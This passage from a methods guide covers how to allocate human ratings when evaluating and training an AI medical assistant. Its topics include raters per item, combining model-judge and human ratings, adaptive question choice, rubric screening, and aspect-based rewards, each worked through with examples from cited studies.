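A team using split forms also has to choose which questions go together. It can't calculate a correlation between two aspects from the same rater's answers unless some forms include both. Eight aspects make 28 pairs, so rotating them evenly would put each pair on about 71 of the 2,000 forms. The aspects don't all need the same number of ratings. If every form included dose safety and one of the other seven aspects, dose safety would get 2,000 ratings and each of the others about 286.

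### When several raters per output are worth it

Some researchers recommend far more than one rater per item. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated comparisons between two models that label items, such as comments that might be toxic. One model gave labels in the same proportions as human raters, while noise partly distorted the other's proportions. They then checked how many human ratings a statistical test needed to tell the models apart.

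The best number of raters per item depended on how the models were scored. When a model only had to match the most common human label, one or two raters worked best for four of the five sets of labels. When it had to match the share of raters who chose each label, the best number was between 40 and 240. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) likewise recommend more items to measure agreement with the majority and more raters to capture the range of opinion.

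These simulations treated the ratings of each item as independent, although the same person usually rates many items. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) removed this assumption with a *bootstrap*, which builds new datasets by drawing repeatedly from real ratings. They drew items and raters separately, so that a strict rater could stay strict across items. They also ran versions that drew new raters for every item. In each comparison, one model's labels came from the human ratings, and the other's were a copy with a fraction altered at random (30% in the results below).

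Each cell shows the smallest tested budget that separated the models and the number of raters per item that gave the clearest result at that budget. DICES is the set of chatbot safety ratings described earlier, and Toxicity is a set of social media comments.

| Data | Raters in the simulation | Matching the majority label | Matching the share choosing each label |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| DICES | New for each conversation | 5,000 ratings, 40 per item | 1,000 ratings, 40 per item |
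| DICES | Same for all conversations | 5,000 ratings, 40 per item | 1,000 ratings, 100 per item |
| Toxicity | New for each comment | 500 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 9 per item |
| Toxicity | Same within each batch of comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 20 per item |

Keeping track of raters increased both the budget needed for Toxicity and the best number of raters for measuring the range of opinion. The exact numbers are less certain. The researchers tested no more than 100 raters per item, so the best number for DICES could be higher. The result also depends on how the simulation generates ratings. For matching the majority on DICES, the best number of raters was one in the 2025 simulation and 40 in this one.

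Results also vary between datasets. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026) report that across seven datasets, the smallest sufficient budget for one measure ranged from 200 to 10,000 ratings, and the best number of raters ranged from one to 100.

The simple formula is about the average score of many outputs, while the simulations that favour many raters are about how opinion divides on each item, which a single rating can't show. If 30% of patients find an answer insulting, asking one patient gives an estimate of either 0% or 100%. The standard error of the estimated share is about 20 percentage points with five patients, 10 with 20 and 5 with 100. But to estimate how often patients feel insulted on average, the team should still ask one patient about each answer and cover as many answers as possible.

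Lasting differences between raters explain another part of the gap. In the DICES simulation with the same raters throughout, everyone rated every conversation, so more raters per conversation also meant more raters in total. A team can use more raters in total without assigning more to each conversation. With 20 doctors, 2,000 ratings and the variances used above, the margin of error for the average is ±0.20 if all the doctors rate the same 100 answers, and ±0.15 if each rates a different 100.

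Spreading ratings across more items can be better even when the goal is to predict a panel's votes. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) reports that, on three collections of emotion labels, spreading the budget beat concentrating it on fewer items at all 15 budget settings, and 14 of the differences were statistically significant. Extra votes on the same item helped, but by less each time. On one dataset, the first additional vote reduced the prediction penalty (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual votes) by 0.58, and the next by 0.22.

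### Sending more raters to contested outputs

If the team needs to know how patients judge each answer, it could assign more raters to the answers on which they are likely to disagree. For a fixed number of ratings, the average error across answers is smallest when each answer's number of raters is proportional to the standard deviation of its ratings.

Suppose the team has 400 answers and a budget of 2,000 ratings. Half the answers are uncontroversial, with a rating variance of 0.25, and half are contested, with a variance of 2.25. Five raters for each answer would give an average error variance of 0.25. Contested answers have three times the standard deviation of uncontroversial ones (1.5 versus 0.5), so they should get three times as many raters, an average of 7.5 per answer versus 2.5. This reduces the average error variance to 0.20.

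But the team has to know which answers are contested before anyone rates them. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) used ratings of offensive, hateful and toxic language to train models that predict rater disagreement from the text alone. The correlation between predicted and observed variance ranged from 0.29 to 0.45, depending on the dataset and method.

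In the example, a forecast that put 70% of the answers in the right group would have a correlation of 0.4 with the truth. Giving 7.5 raters to each answer forecast to be contested would then increase the average error variance to 0.28, because 30% of the contested answers would get too few raters. Such an uneven split would reduce the error variance only if the forecast were more than 81% accurate. At 70% accuracy, the best split is about 5.8 raters for each answer forecast to be contested and 4.2 for each of the others, which reduces the error variance by less than 3%.

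This may be too pessimistic. Zhang and Çöltekin's datasets averaged about four to 11 ratings per item, so the observed variances were noisy, which lowers correlations. Zhang and Çöltekin also used a small text-embedding model.

The harder problem is that the models often missed the most divided items. Zhang and Çöltekin measure polarisation with an *opposition index*:

$$2 \times \min(P_{\text{low}}, P_{\text{high}}) \times (1 - P_{\text{mid}})$$

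The three values of $P$ are the shares of raters choosing the low, high and middle parts of the scale. The index is 1 if half the raters call a comment harmless and half call it offensive, and 0 if everyone chooses the middle. The models tended to underestimate high values of the index, so a team relying on their estimates might assign too few raters to the items that need the most.

Even with a good forecast, extra raters won't fix a vague question. The team should also average the ratings for each answer before averaging across answers. Otherwise, contested answers will count more just because more people rated them.

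### Combining human and model ratings

A model judge can rate thousands of answers for the price of a few human ratings, but its average may be wrong. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, show how to use human ratings of some outputs to correct a judge's ratings of all of them. Let $G_t$ be the judge's rating of output $t$ and $H_t$ the human's. A random draw with probability $\pi_t$ decides whether a human rates the output, and $\xi_t$ is 1 if so and 0 if not. The estimate of the average human rating is

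$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[G_t + \frac{\xi_t}{\pi_t}(H_t - G_t)\right]$$

For an output that no human rates, the estimate uses the judge's rating. If a human does rate the output, the estimate takes the human's rating minus the judge's, divides it by the probability that a human rates the output, and adds the result to the judge's rating. Suppose the judge gives an answer 4, a doctor would give it 2, and each answer has a one-in-four chance of being rated by a doctor. The answer contributes 4 if no doctor rates it and $4 + (2-4)/0.25 = -4$ if one does. Its average contribution is $0.75 \times 4 + 0.25 \times (-4) = 2$, which is the doctor's rating.

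The estimate is therefore unbiased even if the judge is poor, though it will be noisier. Every output needs some chance of a human rating, because if doctors saw only the answers the judge was unsure about, nobody would correct its confident mistakes.

The next decision is how often to ask a human. Let $c_g$ and $c_h$ be the costs of a judge's rating and a human's, and let MSE be the average squared difference between the two ratings. If every output has the same chance of a human rating, the best probability is

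$$p = \sqrt{\frac{c_g}{c_h} \times \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{Var}(H) - \text{MSE}}}$$

A more accurate or cheaper judge lowers this probability. If the MSE is at least $c_h/(c_h+c_g)$ of the variance of the human ratings, then under this rule humans should rate everything without the judge.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also derive an *active* rule, under which humans more often rate outputs that the judge is likely to get wrong. The probability that a human rates an output is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on it, up to a threshold error above which a human always rates the output. If the expected squared error is 0.04 for questions about sleep and 0.36 for questions about doses, doctors should rate dose answers three times as often as sleep answers, as long as both errors are below the threshold.

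### When mixing saves money

Putting the best fixed probability into their formulas for cost and error gives the budget needed, as a share of what human ratings alone would cost for the same precision:

$$\frac{\left(\sqrt{\text{MSE}} + \sqrt{(c_g/c_h)(\text{Var}(H) - \text{MSE})}\right)^2}{\text{Var}(H)}$$

The table assumes that the judge's rating costs 1% as much as a doctor's. In the first three rows, as in the rest of the example, real differences between outputs contribute 0.5 to the variance of doctors' ratings and rater error contributes 1. In the last two rows, doctors make no errors.

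| Variance of doctors' ratings | Judge's MSE | Share of outputs doctors rate | Saving |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 14% | 24% |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 20% | 12% |
| 1.5 | 1.4 | 37% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 5% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 12% | 30% |

The judge in the first row always gives the score that an answer deserves, but the doctors' ratings have a variance of 1 around that score, so the MSE can't be lower. Mixing saves most on aspects that people judge consistently, because when raters are noisy, much of the human effort goes into averaging out their own errors.

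With the judge in the second row, the team's 6,000 minutes would cover about 9,500 answers, and doctors would rate about 1,900 of them. The margin of error would fall only from ±0.054 to ±0.050.

Angelopoulos and colleagues found larger savings when they estimated how often GPT-4's answers beat Claude 2.1's. The active rule needed about 40% of the usual budget to reach a typical error of 0.05. But the expensive rater in this test was a majority vote over ten ratings by Gemini 1.5 Flash, so the result doesn't show how much human time a team would save. Another test used human judgements of whether answers were correct and supported by a source. Mixing still helped, but the active rule was only slightly better than a fixed probability. The model's estimates of its own uncertainty were far from perfect.

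A poor judge can also make results worse. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, combined human labels with those of three recent models to estimate how opinion, hate speech and types of protest varied between sources, places and years. On the hate speech data, a direct correction like the one above gave larger errors than human labels alone for two of the three models, even when it used the probabilities that the model gave to each label instead of only its top choice. Using the probabilities reduced the direct correction's errors by 3% to 21% across the nine combinations of model and dataset. A correction that first learned from the human labels how to adjust the model's output gave smaller errors than human labels alone in all nine.

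The best mix is different for training data, where the goal is an accurate model rather than an unbiased average. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) describes experiments on five yes/no tasks, with good labels costing $1 and weak ones $0.10. Buying only weak labels was best with budgets up to $64, a mixture was best between $256 and $1,024, and only good labels were worth buying above that. By contrast, the best share of human ratings in the evaluation formula doesn't depend on the total budget.

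### One way to spend the 6,000 minutes

A plan for the medical team could look like this, with doctors, laypeople and patients each rating what they are best placed to judge:

| Task | Outputs | Raters per output | Minutes per rating | Total minutes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Doctors rate correctness and completeness | 1,000 | 1 | 3 | 3,000 |
| A second doctor rates some of the same answers | 100 | 1 | 3 | 300 |
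| Doctors rate extra answers, half with planted wrong doses | 100 | 1 | 3 | 300 |
| Laypeople rate relevance and clarity | 400 | 1 | 3 | 1,200 |
| Patients rate tone | 24 | 20 | 2.5 | 1,200 |

If we ignore lasting differences between raters, the margin of error would be about ±0.08 for the doctors' aspects and ±0.12 for relevance and clarity. It would be ±0.30 for tone, because that average comes from only 24 answers. If 480 patients each rated a different answer, the margin for tone would fall to ±0.11, but the team would no longer see which answers divide patients. The team should use 24 answers if it wants to learn what kinds of phrasing offend people, and 480 if it wants to track the assistant's tone from one version to the next.

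## Can the next question be chosen as ratings arrive?

The plan in the previous section fixes every question before the first doctor starts work. But ratings arrive one at a time, and an early rating can make a later question pointless. If a doctor has marked an answer as dangerous, a question about its layout won't help the team decide whether to release it. In *adaptive questioning*, a program picks each question based on the earlier answers. The list of possible aspects and the number of raters per output can stay as planned.

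### Expected information gain

To compare questions, the team needs to estimate how much it would learn from each. The usual measure starts from *entropy*, which expresses uncertainty in bits. If the possible explanations have probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Two equally likely explanations have an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty has an entropy of zero. The *expected information gain* of a question is the entropy now, minus the average entropy after the answer:

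$$\text{gain}(q) = H_{\text{now}} - \sum_{a} P(a)\, H_{\text{after answer } a}$$

When questions take different amounts of time, the team can divide each gain by the minutes it costs.

Suppose a doctor gives one of the medical assistant's answers a low overall score, and the team wants to know why. It believes that a single fault is responsible: a factual mistake (50%), a missing warning (25%) or unclear wording (25%). The entropy is 1.5 bits. If raters always answer correctly, the options look like this:

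| Question | Minutes | Expected gain (bits) | Gain per minute |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Are all the facts correct? | 3 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Is a warning missing? | 1.5 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Is the wording clear? | 0.5 | 0.81 | 1.62 |

One cycle of the method then runs as follows:

1. The program calculates the gain per minute for every question and picks the highest, which is the one about wording.
2. A rater says that the wording is clear.
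3. The program rules out unclear wording and rescales the other probabilities. A factual mistake now has a probability of two thirds and a missing warning one third, so the entropy is 0.92 bits.
4. The program recalculates the gains. Either remaining question would settle the matter, so it picks the one about warnings, which takes half as long.

This order takes 1.6 minutes on average. Starting with the facts, which has the largest gain before dividing by time, would take 3.25.

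To choose questions well, the team needs a rough idea of how reliable its raters are on each aspect. If doctors answer the question about warnings correctly only 80% of the time, its gain in step 4 falls from 0.92 bits to 0.25, or 0.17 bits per minute. Checking the facts is then the better use of time, at 0.31 bits per minute.

### Adding feature questions to overall choices

The same reasoning applies to training data, where the unknown is how much people care about each aspect, usually called a *feature* in this field. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun et al., 2024) tested whether questions about features help a reward model learn from fewer comparisons. The study used randomly chosen pairs, so it measures the value of feature questions but not of adaptive choice.

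In their main task, people compared mushrooms that varied in texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell. The researchers asked which mushroom was better, and also which had the better colour, shape and so on. They trained the reward model to predict both kinds of choice, with equal weight on each.

They also asked which features had mattered, and treated any feature the person didn't mention as irrelevant to that choice. If someone prefers mushroom A for its colour and shape, then swapping the two mushrooms' weights shouldn't change the choice. Each combination of such swaps produces another training example without another question. When only one of six features matters and the mushrooms differ on all of them, a single choice yields 31 extra examples ($2^5 - 1$).

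With simulated answers, the full method needed fewer comparisons to learn accurate rewards than learning from overall choices alone. The advantage was largest when only one feature mattered, as expected from the arithmetic. Feature comparisons and swaps each helped on their own. The method also beat overall choices on a flight-booking task with eight features, in which GPT-4 identified the features in descriptions that people had written for an earlier study.

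Peng and colleagues then recruited 36 people, 12 for each type of question, who each answered 30 questions about mushrooms. The full method again learned fastest. However, the researchers had taught participants to apply a formula for tastiness, so the participants knew exactly which features mattered. A patient who prefers one medical answer to another may not know which features led to that preference.

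The effect on effort is hard to interpret. People who compared features as well as mushrooms took longer and were more frustrated than those who made only overall choices. A third group made the same comparisons and also described which features mattered, but showed no significant increase in time or frustration. Peng and colleagues suggest that describing one's reasons feels natural. Each group had only 12 people, so chance differences between the groups could also explain the result.

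For medical answers, the riskiest step is treating an unmentioned feature as irrelevant. Suppose a patient prefers an answer for its friendly tone and doesn't notice that its dose is safe while the other answer's is not. Swapping the doses would create a training example in which the preferred answer contains the dangerous dose. Peng and colleagues limit such errors by swapping only the values in the pair at hand, and they note that features of text can be hard to swap. Neither point helps here, because both doses are in the pair and are easy to swap.

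### Directing attention to chosen features

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) choose the questions adaptively in *Asking Smarter Questions*. In their experiments, someone first shows a robot arm how to do a task, such as carrying a cup of coffee past a laptop and a person. The demonstrations may clearly show that the cup should stay away from the laptop but reveal little about how far it should stay from the person. An earlier method by the same researchers sorts the features into well taught, poorly taught and irrelevant.

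The new method uses this sorting to set the robot's starting beliefs. For well-taught features, it keeps what the demonstrations showed. For poorly taught ones, it discards the demonstrations and treats any weight as equally plausible, and it assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. The person then compares pairs of movements, and the program picks each pair by *mutual information*, which is another name for expected information gain. An equivalent formula is easier to compute:

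$$\text{gain} = H(\text{choice}) - \text{average of } H(\text{choice} \mid \text{weights})$$

The program draws many plausible sets of weights and predicts the person's choice under each. If half the sets confidently predict A and half confidently predict B, the information gain is close to 1 bit. If every set gives A and B equal odds, the gain is zero, because the answer would be random whatever the weights were. Most of the remaining uncertainty is in the poorly taught features, so the method tends to pick movements that differ on those. Merker and colleagues don't divide the gain by time.

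They can also show the person a message that names the poorly taught features and asks them to focus on those. The probability of choosing A is then

$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_l \beta_l w_l d_l\Big)$$

where $d_l$ is the difference between A and B on feature $l$, $w_l$ is how much the person cares about it, and $\beta_l$ is how much attention they give it. Without a message, $\beta_l$ is the same for every feature. With one, it is zero for every feature that the message doesn't name.

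In simulations covering 20 combinations of poorly taught features, the new starting beliefs improved results by 13.0% after five comparisons and 11.3% after ten. The baseline also chose its pairs by information gain, so these figures measure the value of better starting beliefs, not how much adaptive choice contributes.

Twelve people then tried the method with and without the new starting beliefs, and with and without the messages. Both changes significantly improved what the robot learned after ten comparisons, and each helped more when combined with the other. The messages also made the comparisons easier and reduced the workload. But the researchers had told participants the goals of the task, and the program was given the features that the simulated teaching had neglected. In ordinary use, it would have to infer those features and would sometimes get them wrong.

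### When people consider more than the named features

The method assumes that people who see a message ignore everything it doesn't name. Suppose movement A keeps the cup one unit further from the person than B does but brings it two units closer to the laptop, and someone cares equally about keeping the cup away from both, with weights of 1. If the message names only distance from the person and they consider nothing else, they will choose A 73% of the time. If they also consider the laptop, the difference between A's score and B's becomes $1 - 2 = -1$, and they will choose A only 27% of the time. A program that assumes they ignored the laptop would infer from these choices that they want the robot to come closer to people.

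Other features that differ at random from one pair to the next mostly add noise. But if they tend to differ in the same direction, as when warmer medical answers are also longer, more comparisons will increase the program's confidence in a wrong conclusion.

Merker and colleagues' simulations don't measure this damage, because the simulated people followed the messages perfectly. The results with real participants suggest that people comply well enough for the messages to help over ten comparisons. But one participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature, and another preferred to balance all the features. The halo effect is another reason to doubt that people can ignore the other features completely.

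A team could test whether raters follow instructions by showing them pairs that differ only in features they weren't asked to judge. If patients are told to judge only tone and two answers have the same tone, they should choose each about half the time. A strong preference would mean that something else is influencing them.

Perfect compliance causes a different problem. In simulations where the teaching had neglected only one feature, results with messages improved over the first few comparisons and then got worse. The person's choices showed how much they cared about the named feature, but not how to balance it against the others. The method limits the total size of the weights, so as its estimate for the named feature became more certain, it gave the other features too little weight. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention as the uncertainty shrinks. The medical team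 could do this by mixing questions about tone with overall choices.

### Item response theory

When the questions are yes/no criteria, a common way to calculate their value is *item response theory*, which test designers use to work out how much each exam question reveals about a student. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, apply it to the criteria in a rubric. Each output has an unknown quality $z$. Each criterion has a *difficulty* $b$, the quality at which an output has an even chance of passing, and a *discrimination* $a$, which determines how sharply that chance rises with quality. In the most common version, the chance of passing is

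$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(z-b)}}$$

A criterion tells a rater more about quality if $p$ changes quickly as quality changes, and less if the verdict is largely a matter of luck. The information in a criterion is therefore the slope of $p$ squared, divided by the variance of a yes/no verdict:

$$I = \frac{\big(a\,p(1-p)\big)^2}{p(1-p)} = a^2 p(1-p)$$

With $a = 2$, a criterion's information is 1.0 when half of outputs at a given quality pass it, and 0.19 when 95% do. The standard error of the quality estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information, so reaching a standard error of 0.2 would take 25 criteria with a 50% pass rate, or about 132 with a 95% pass rate.

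Yazdani and colleagues replace this curve with one based on the normal distribution, so information falls more slowly. A criterion that 95% of outputs pass then keeps 35% of its maximum information instead of 19%.

### Adaptive choice compared with a fixed ranking

Yazdani and colleagues wanted to reduce the cost of training language models with rubrics. The model in training writes eight answers to each prompt, and GPT-5.5 judges whether each answer meets each criterion. To choose criteria adaptively, the method repeats four steps:

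1. A small neural network reads the prompt and the criteria and predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination.
2. The program estimates the quality of each answer from the verdicts so far.
3. It adds up each remaining criterion's information over the eight answers and picks the criterion with the highest total.
4. GPT-5.5 judges all eight answers on that criterion, and the program returns to step 2.

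The researchers counted how many criteria they could leave unjudged while keeping an average correlation of 95% with the training signal from the full rubric. They compared four ways of choosing criteria on answers from models before and after training, and averaged the figures over four datasets.

| Choice of criteria | Left unjudged, before training | Left unjudged, after training |
|---|---:|---:|
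| Random | 9.0% | 10.0% |
| Highest discrimination first | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Most information first, ranked in advance | 19.6% | 19.3% |
| Most information first, updated after each verdict | 18.5% | 21.0% |

Adaptive choice saved about twice as many judgements as random choice, but a ranking of criteria fixed in advance did almost as well, and slightly better before training. Nearly all the saving therefore came from knowing which criteria are informative rather than from responding to the verdicts. A fixed ranking is also much easier to run with human raters, since they can all use the same form.

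Larger cuts reduced performance. A model trained with an adaptively chosen half of the criteria later met about 1.2 percentage points fewer criteria than one trained with all of them, and a model trained with a random half met 1.6 points fewer. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the 0.4-point difference between the two methods could easily be chance.

A model judged every criterion in these tests, and people may behave differently. When GPT-5.5 judged the same items three times, only 1.3% of its verdicts differed from its majority verdict. Physicians disagreed with each other far more often on HealthBench. GPT-5.5 also judged each criterion in a separate request, so one verdict couldn't influence the next. If a doctor answers several questions at once, the halo effect could make the formula count one impression several times.

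Another limitation is that Yazdani and colleagues intend their method for rubrics whose criteria all indicate a single quality. A medical answer can be clear but wrong, and a program that assumes one scale might treat several passes on clarity as evidence that the facts are right. The medical team would need a separate scale for each group of aspects that tend to rise and fall together.

### Screening criteria that graders apply inconsistently

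An informative criterion is little use if graders interpret it differently. *CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) therefore screens criteria for consistency before choosing the most informative ones. An older method kept a criterion only if all graders agreed on every output. That rule would usually discard even a perfectly clear criterion if three graders applied it to ten outputs and each made mistakes 5% of the time, because they would agree on all ten only 21% of the time.

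Chen and colleagues instead estimate the probability that graders will agree on an output:

$$\hat{q} = \frac{1 + \text{outputs with full agreement}}{2 + \text{outputs graded}}$$

A criterion with full agreement among raters on nine of ten outputs has an estimate of 10/12, or 0.83, and one with full agreement on eight of ten has an estimate of 0.75. A threshold of 0.80 would keep the first criterion and drop the second.

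On a set of legal tasks, this threshold raised agreement with human labels from a kappa of 0.60 to 0.74. In the rest of the study, the graders were models. On two sets of financial tasks, the screen removed more than half of the criteria, and agreement rose there too. Part of this improvement is unavoidable, because dropping contested criteria leaves the easier ones. The method needs at least three graders and can't detect mistakes that they all make.

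A low score also doesn't mean an aspect is unimportant. If physicians disagree about whether answers communicate risks, for example, the medical team should try rewriting the question before considering whether to drop it.

After screening, Chen and colleagues select a short list of criteria that together give the most information across the range of systems, and keep it fixed during grading. On financial decision tasks, 49 selected criteria were enough to reproduce the ranking of 15 systems to the target accuracy, while random selection needed 131. This supports the finding that a well-chosen fixed list can save a lot of grading, even without choosing criteria as ratings arrive.

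### Criteria that almost every output passes

The main danger of choosing questions by information, as with choosing aspects by predictive validity, is that it pushes out questions about rare, severe failures. If one answer in 200 contains a dangerous dose and $a = 2$, a criterion about dose safety has information of $4 \times 0.995 \times 0.005 = 0.02$, one-fiftieth as much as a criterion that half the answers pass. A program that ranks answers by general quality would almost never pick the dose criterion.

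The problem is worse if no answer in a trial batch fails. Chen and colleagues assign zero information to any criterion with the same verdict on every output, so their method can't select it. In Yazdani and colleagues' data, between 52% and 81% of criteria had the same verdict for every answer to a prompt. Many of those criteria may be trivial, but we can't tell from the verdicts alone whether a criterion is trivial or is a safeguard that every answer happened to pass. If the method leaves out a check for dangerous doses, a new version of the assistant could start recommending them without anyone being asked to check.

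A failure on an easy criterion is very informative. Under Yazdani and colleagues' model, a failure on a criterion with a 90% chance of passing moves the quality estimate nine times as much as a pass does, before the estimate adjusts. But expected information also depends on how often failures occur, and their rarity outweighs their strength as evidence.

Choosing a more specific goal doesn't solve the problem. If the team asks only whether an answer contains a dangerous dose, the uncertainty before anyone checks is 0.05 bits, because the answer is almost certainly safe. Bits measure uncertainty, not how harmful a mistake would be. Chen and colleagues say that safety-critical tasks need *expected violation loss* instead, which depends on both the probability of a failure and its harm. If a dangerous dose is 1,000 times as harmful as poor layout, a 0.5% chance of one has an expected loss of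 5 units, compared with 0.5 units for a 50% chance of poor layout. They leave selection based on explicitly chosen losses of this kind to future work.

### A fixed core of questions

A simpler remedy is to ask a few safety questions about every answer and choose only the remaining questions by how much information they are expected to provide. Doctors should select the safety questions by how much harm a failure would do, regardless of how often past answers have passed. None of the four studies tested this approach, but its benefit is easy to estimate.

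Suppose each form has two core questions, about dose safety and emergency advice, and a third question that the program chooses. At the times given in the previous section, each form takes 3.5 minutes, so 6,000 minutes would cover 1,714 answers. About 8.6 of them would contain a dangerous dose, and doctors who notice 60% of these would find about five. If the program could choose all three questions and asked about doses on only 5% of forms, doctors would check doses in 86 answers and probably find no dangerous ones.

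The core also gives the team a fair estimate of how often each failure occurs. If doctors checked doses only in answers that already looked doubtful, they would find a higher failure rate than the rate across all answers. The team can avoid this bias in the adaptive questions by giving every question some chance of selection on every answer, then weighting the results to account for that chance. Angelopoulos and colleagues do this when they combine human and model ratings.

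Earlier questions can influence later answers, so doctors should start with the overall score, if there is one, and the core questions, in the same order every time. The adaptive questions should come after these.

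## Do ratings by aspect train better models than overall judgements?

The training algorithm needs a single number for each answer, so a developer who collects ratings by aspect has to combine them first. With an overall judgement, the rater has already combined the aspects. Several research groups have tested whether models learn more from separate ratings, and their results differ.

### Turning aspect scores into one reward

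The most common method is a weighted sum. If an answer scores $s_k$ on aspect $k$ and the designer gives that aspect a weight of $w_k$, the reward is

$$R = \sum_k w_k s_k$$

Suppose the medical assistant writes two answers to the same question. Answer A is accurate but hard to follow, while answer B is easy to follow but contains a mistake.

| | Correctness | Clarity | Reward with equal weights (0.5 and 0.5) | Reward with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 |
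|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Answer A | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Answer B | 3 | 5 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

With equal weights, training pushes the assistant towards answers like B, but it pushes towards answers like A once correctness has a weight above 0.6. A small change in weight near that point can therefore reverse the result, even though the raters' scores stay the same.

An aspect's influence also depends on how much its scores vary. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) at the chipmaker NVIDIA used a reward of 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence. The weight on correctness is 1.8 times the weight on coherence, and raters' correctness scores also varied about twice as much, with a standard deviation of 1.27 compared with 0.65 for coherence. If the reward model's scores vary in the same way, a typical difference in correctness changes the reward about 3.5 times as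 much as a typical difference in coherence.

A designer can instead treat one aspect as a constraint on another, such as by asking for the clearest answer with a correctness score of at least 4. Answer B then loses however clear it is. In training, a common way to do this is to use the reward

$$R = s_{\text{clarity}} + \lambda\,(s_{\text{correctness}} - 4)$$

and to increase $\lambda$ while average correctness is below 4. This version constrains only the average, so many accurate answers can make up for a dangerous one. A team that wants to rule out dangerous doses needs a condition that applies to each answer.

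The third method is to learn the combination from overall judgements. The algorithm fits the weights to best predict which answer people preferred, using the Bradley–Terry formula with each answer's weighted sum as its score. A small neural network can set different weights for each prompt, though these are harder to inspect. Learned weights reproduce any mistakes in the overall judgements, such as patients' failure to notice wrong doses.

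The experiments described here tested weighted sums and learned combinations, so they don't show whether constraints work better.

### Separate rewards for separate errors

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, compared the two kinds of feedback directly. They used T5-large, a small language model by current standards, which read a few passages and wrote an answer to an ambiguous factual question. After training it on 1,000 human-written answers, they collected feedback on its answers to about 2,850 more questions. The same group of crowdworkers gave both kinds:

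- **By aspect.** Workers read one answer to each question. They marked text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, marked statements that were false or that the passages didn't support, and noted missing information.
- **Overall.** Workers saw four answers to each question and compared them in pairs, which took six comparisons. They were told to consider any errors they found but didn't have to mark them.

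Both tasks took about six minutes per question, so the ratings by aspect cost no more. Comparing several long answers is slow too.

Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each of the three aspects. The relevance model gave +1 or −1 after each part of a sentence, and the accuracy model did the same after each full sentence. The completeness model gave one score at the end. The models' scores were weighted 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for accuracy and 0.3 for completeness.

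Workers then judged the trained systems' answers to 200 new questions. The system trained by aspect gave the more complete answer in 19.5% of cases and the less complete one in 9.5%. It also made fewer factual errors and wrote less irrelevant text. It was trained on these qualities, so overall quality is a fairer test. On that measure, it won 30.5% of comparisons (61), lost 24.5% (49) and tied the rest. If the systems were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance nearly 30% of the time.

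The baseline was also weak. The reward model for overall preferences ordered only 57% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing and 71% for the completeness model. Workers agreed more on each aspect than on the overall comparisons, which may explain part of the difference. This supports asking about aspects, but a better reward model for overall preferences might have narrowed the gap between the trained systems.

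The experiment also changed two things at once, because the system trained by aspect received separate rewards for different errors and received them partway through an answer. The timing made it easier for the system to learn which sentence was at fault. A second experiment, in which toxicity was the only aspect, shows how much the timing can matter. An automatic detector scored toxicity from 0 to 1. One system got its whole reward at the end of the text, and the other got a reward after each sentence equal to the drop in toxicity that the sentence caused. These rewards add up to the same total as the single reward, apart from a constant, because the intermediate scores cancel out.

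Training reduced the average toxicity of the worst of four outputs from 0.192 to 0.130 with one reward at the end, and to 0.081 with a reward after each sentence. Some of the benefit in the question-answering experiment may therefore have come from locating the errors. A team that asks doctors to score whole answers for correctness and clarity shouldn't expect the same gain.

### The questions NVIDIA kept and dropped

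NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets give a longer view, because the researchers changed their questions several times.

| Dataset | Size | What raters recorded |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer (2023) | 37,120 responses | Scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity |
| HelpSteer2 (June 2024) | 21,362 responses, two for each prompt | The same five scores |
| HelpSteer2-Preference (October 2024) | 7,118 pairs from HelpSteer2 | Which response was better, by how much and why, in addition to the five scores |
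| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | 40,476 pairs | Which response was better, by how much and why |

Wang and colleagues argued for scoring specific aspects as well as helpfulness because a reward model trained only on choices between responses may learn that longer ones are better, since they are often more helpful. If the model also has to predict verbosity, it can learn to distinguish length from quality.

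Results from HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 show that the quality of the ratings mattered more than their format. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B separately on four datasets and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model should give the better of two responses the higher score. The model trained on HelpSteer scored 66.1%, below those trained on two older preference datasets, HH-RLHF (73.9%) and Open Assistant (79.1%). The model trained on HelpSteer2, which used the same five questions as HelpSteer, scored 88.8%.

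HelpSteer2 had at least three raters per response instead of HelpSteer's one, and most of its responses came from stronger models. Scale AI, which supplied the raters, clarified the guidelines with the researchers during the project, and together they discarded about half of the ratings. Agreement on helpfulness rose from a weighted kappa of 0.47 in the initial collection to 0.79 in the final data. Part of that rise was automatic, because the researchers kept the three ratings that agreed most and removed responses with large disagreements.

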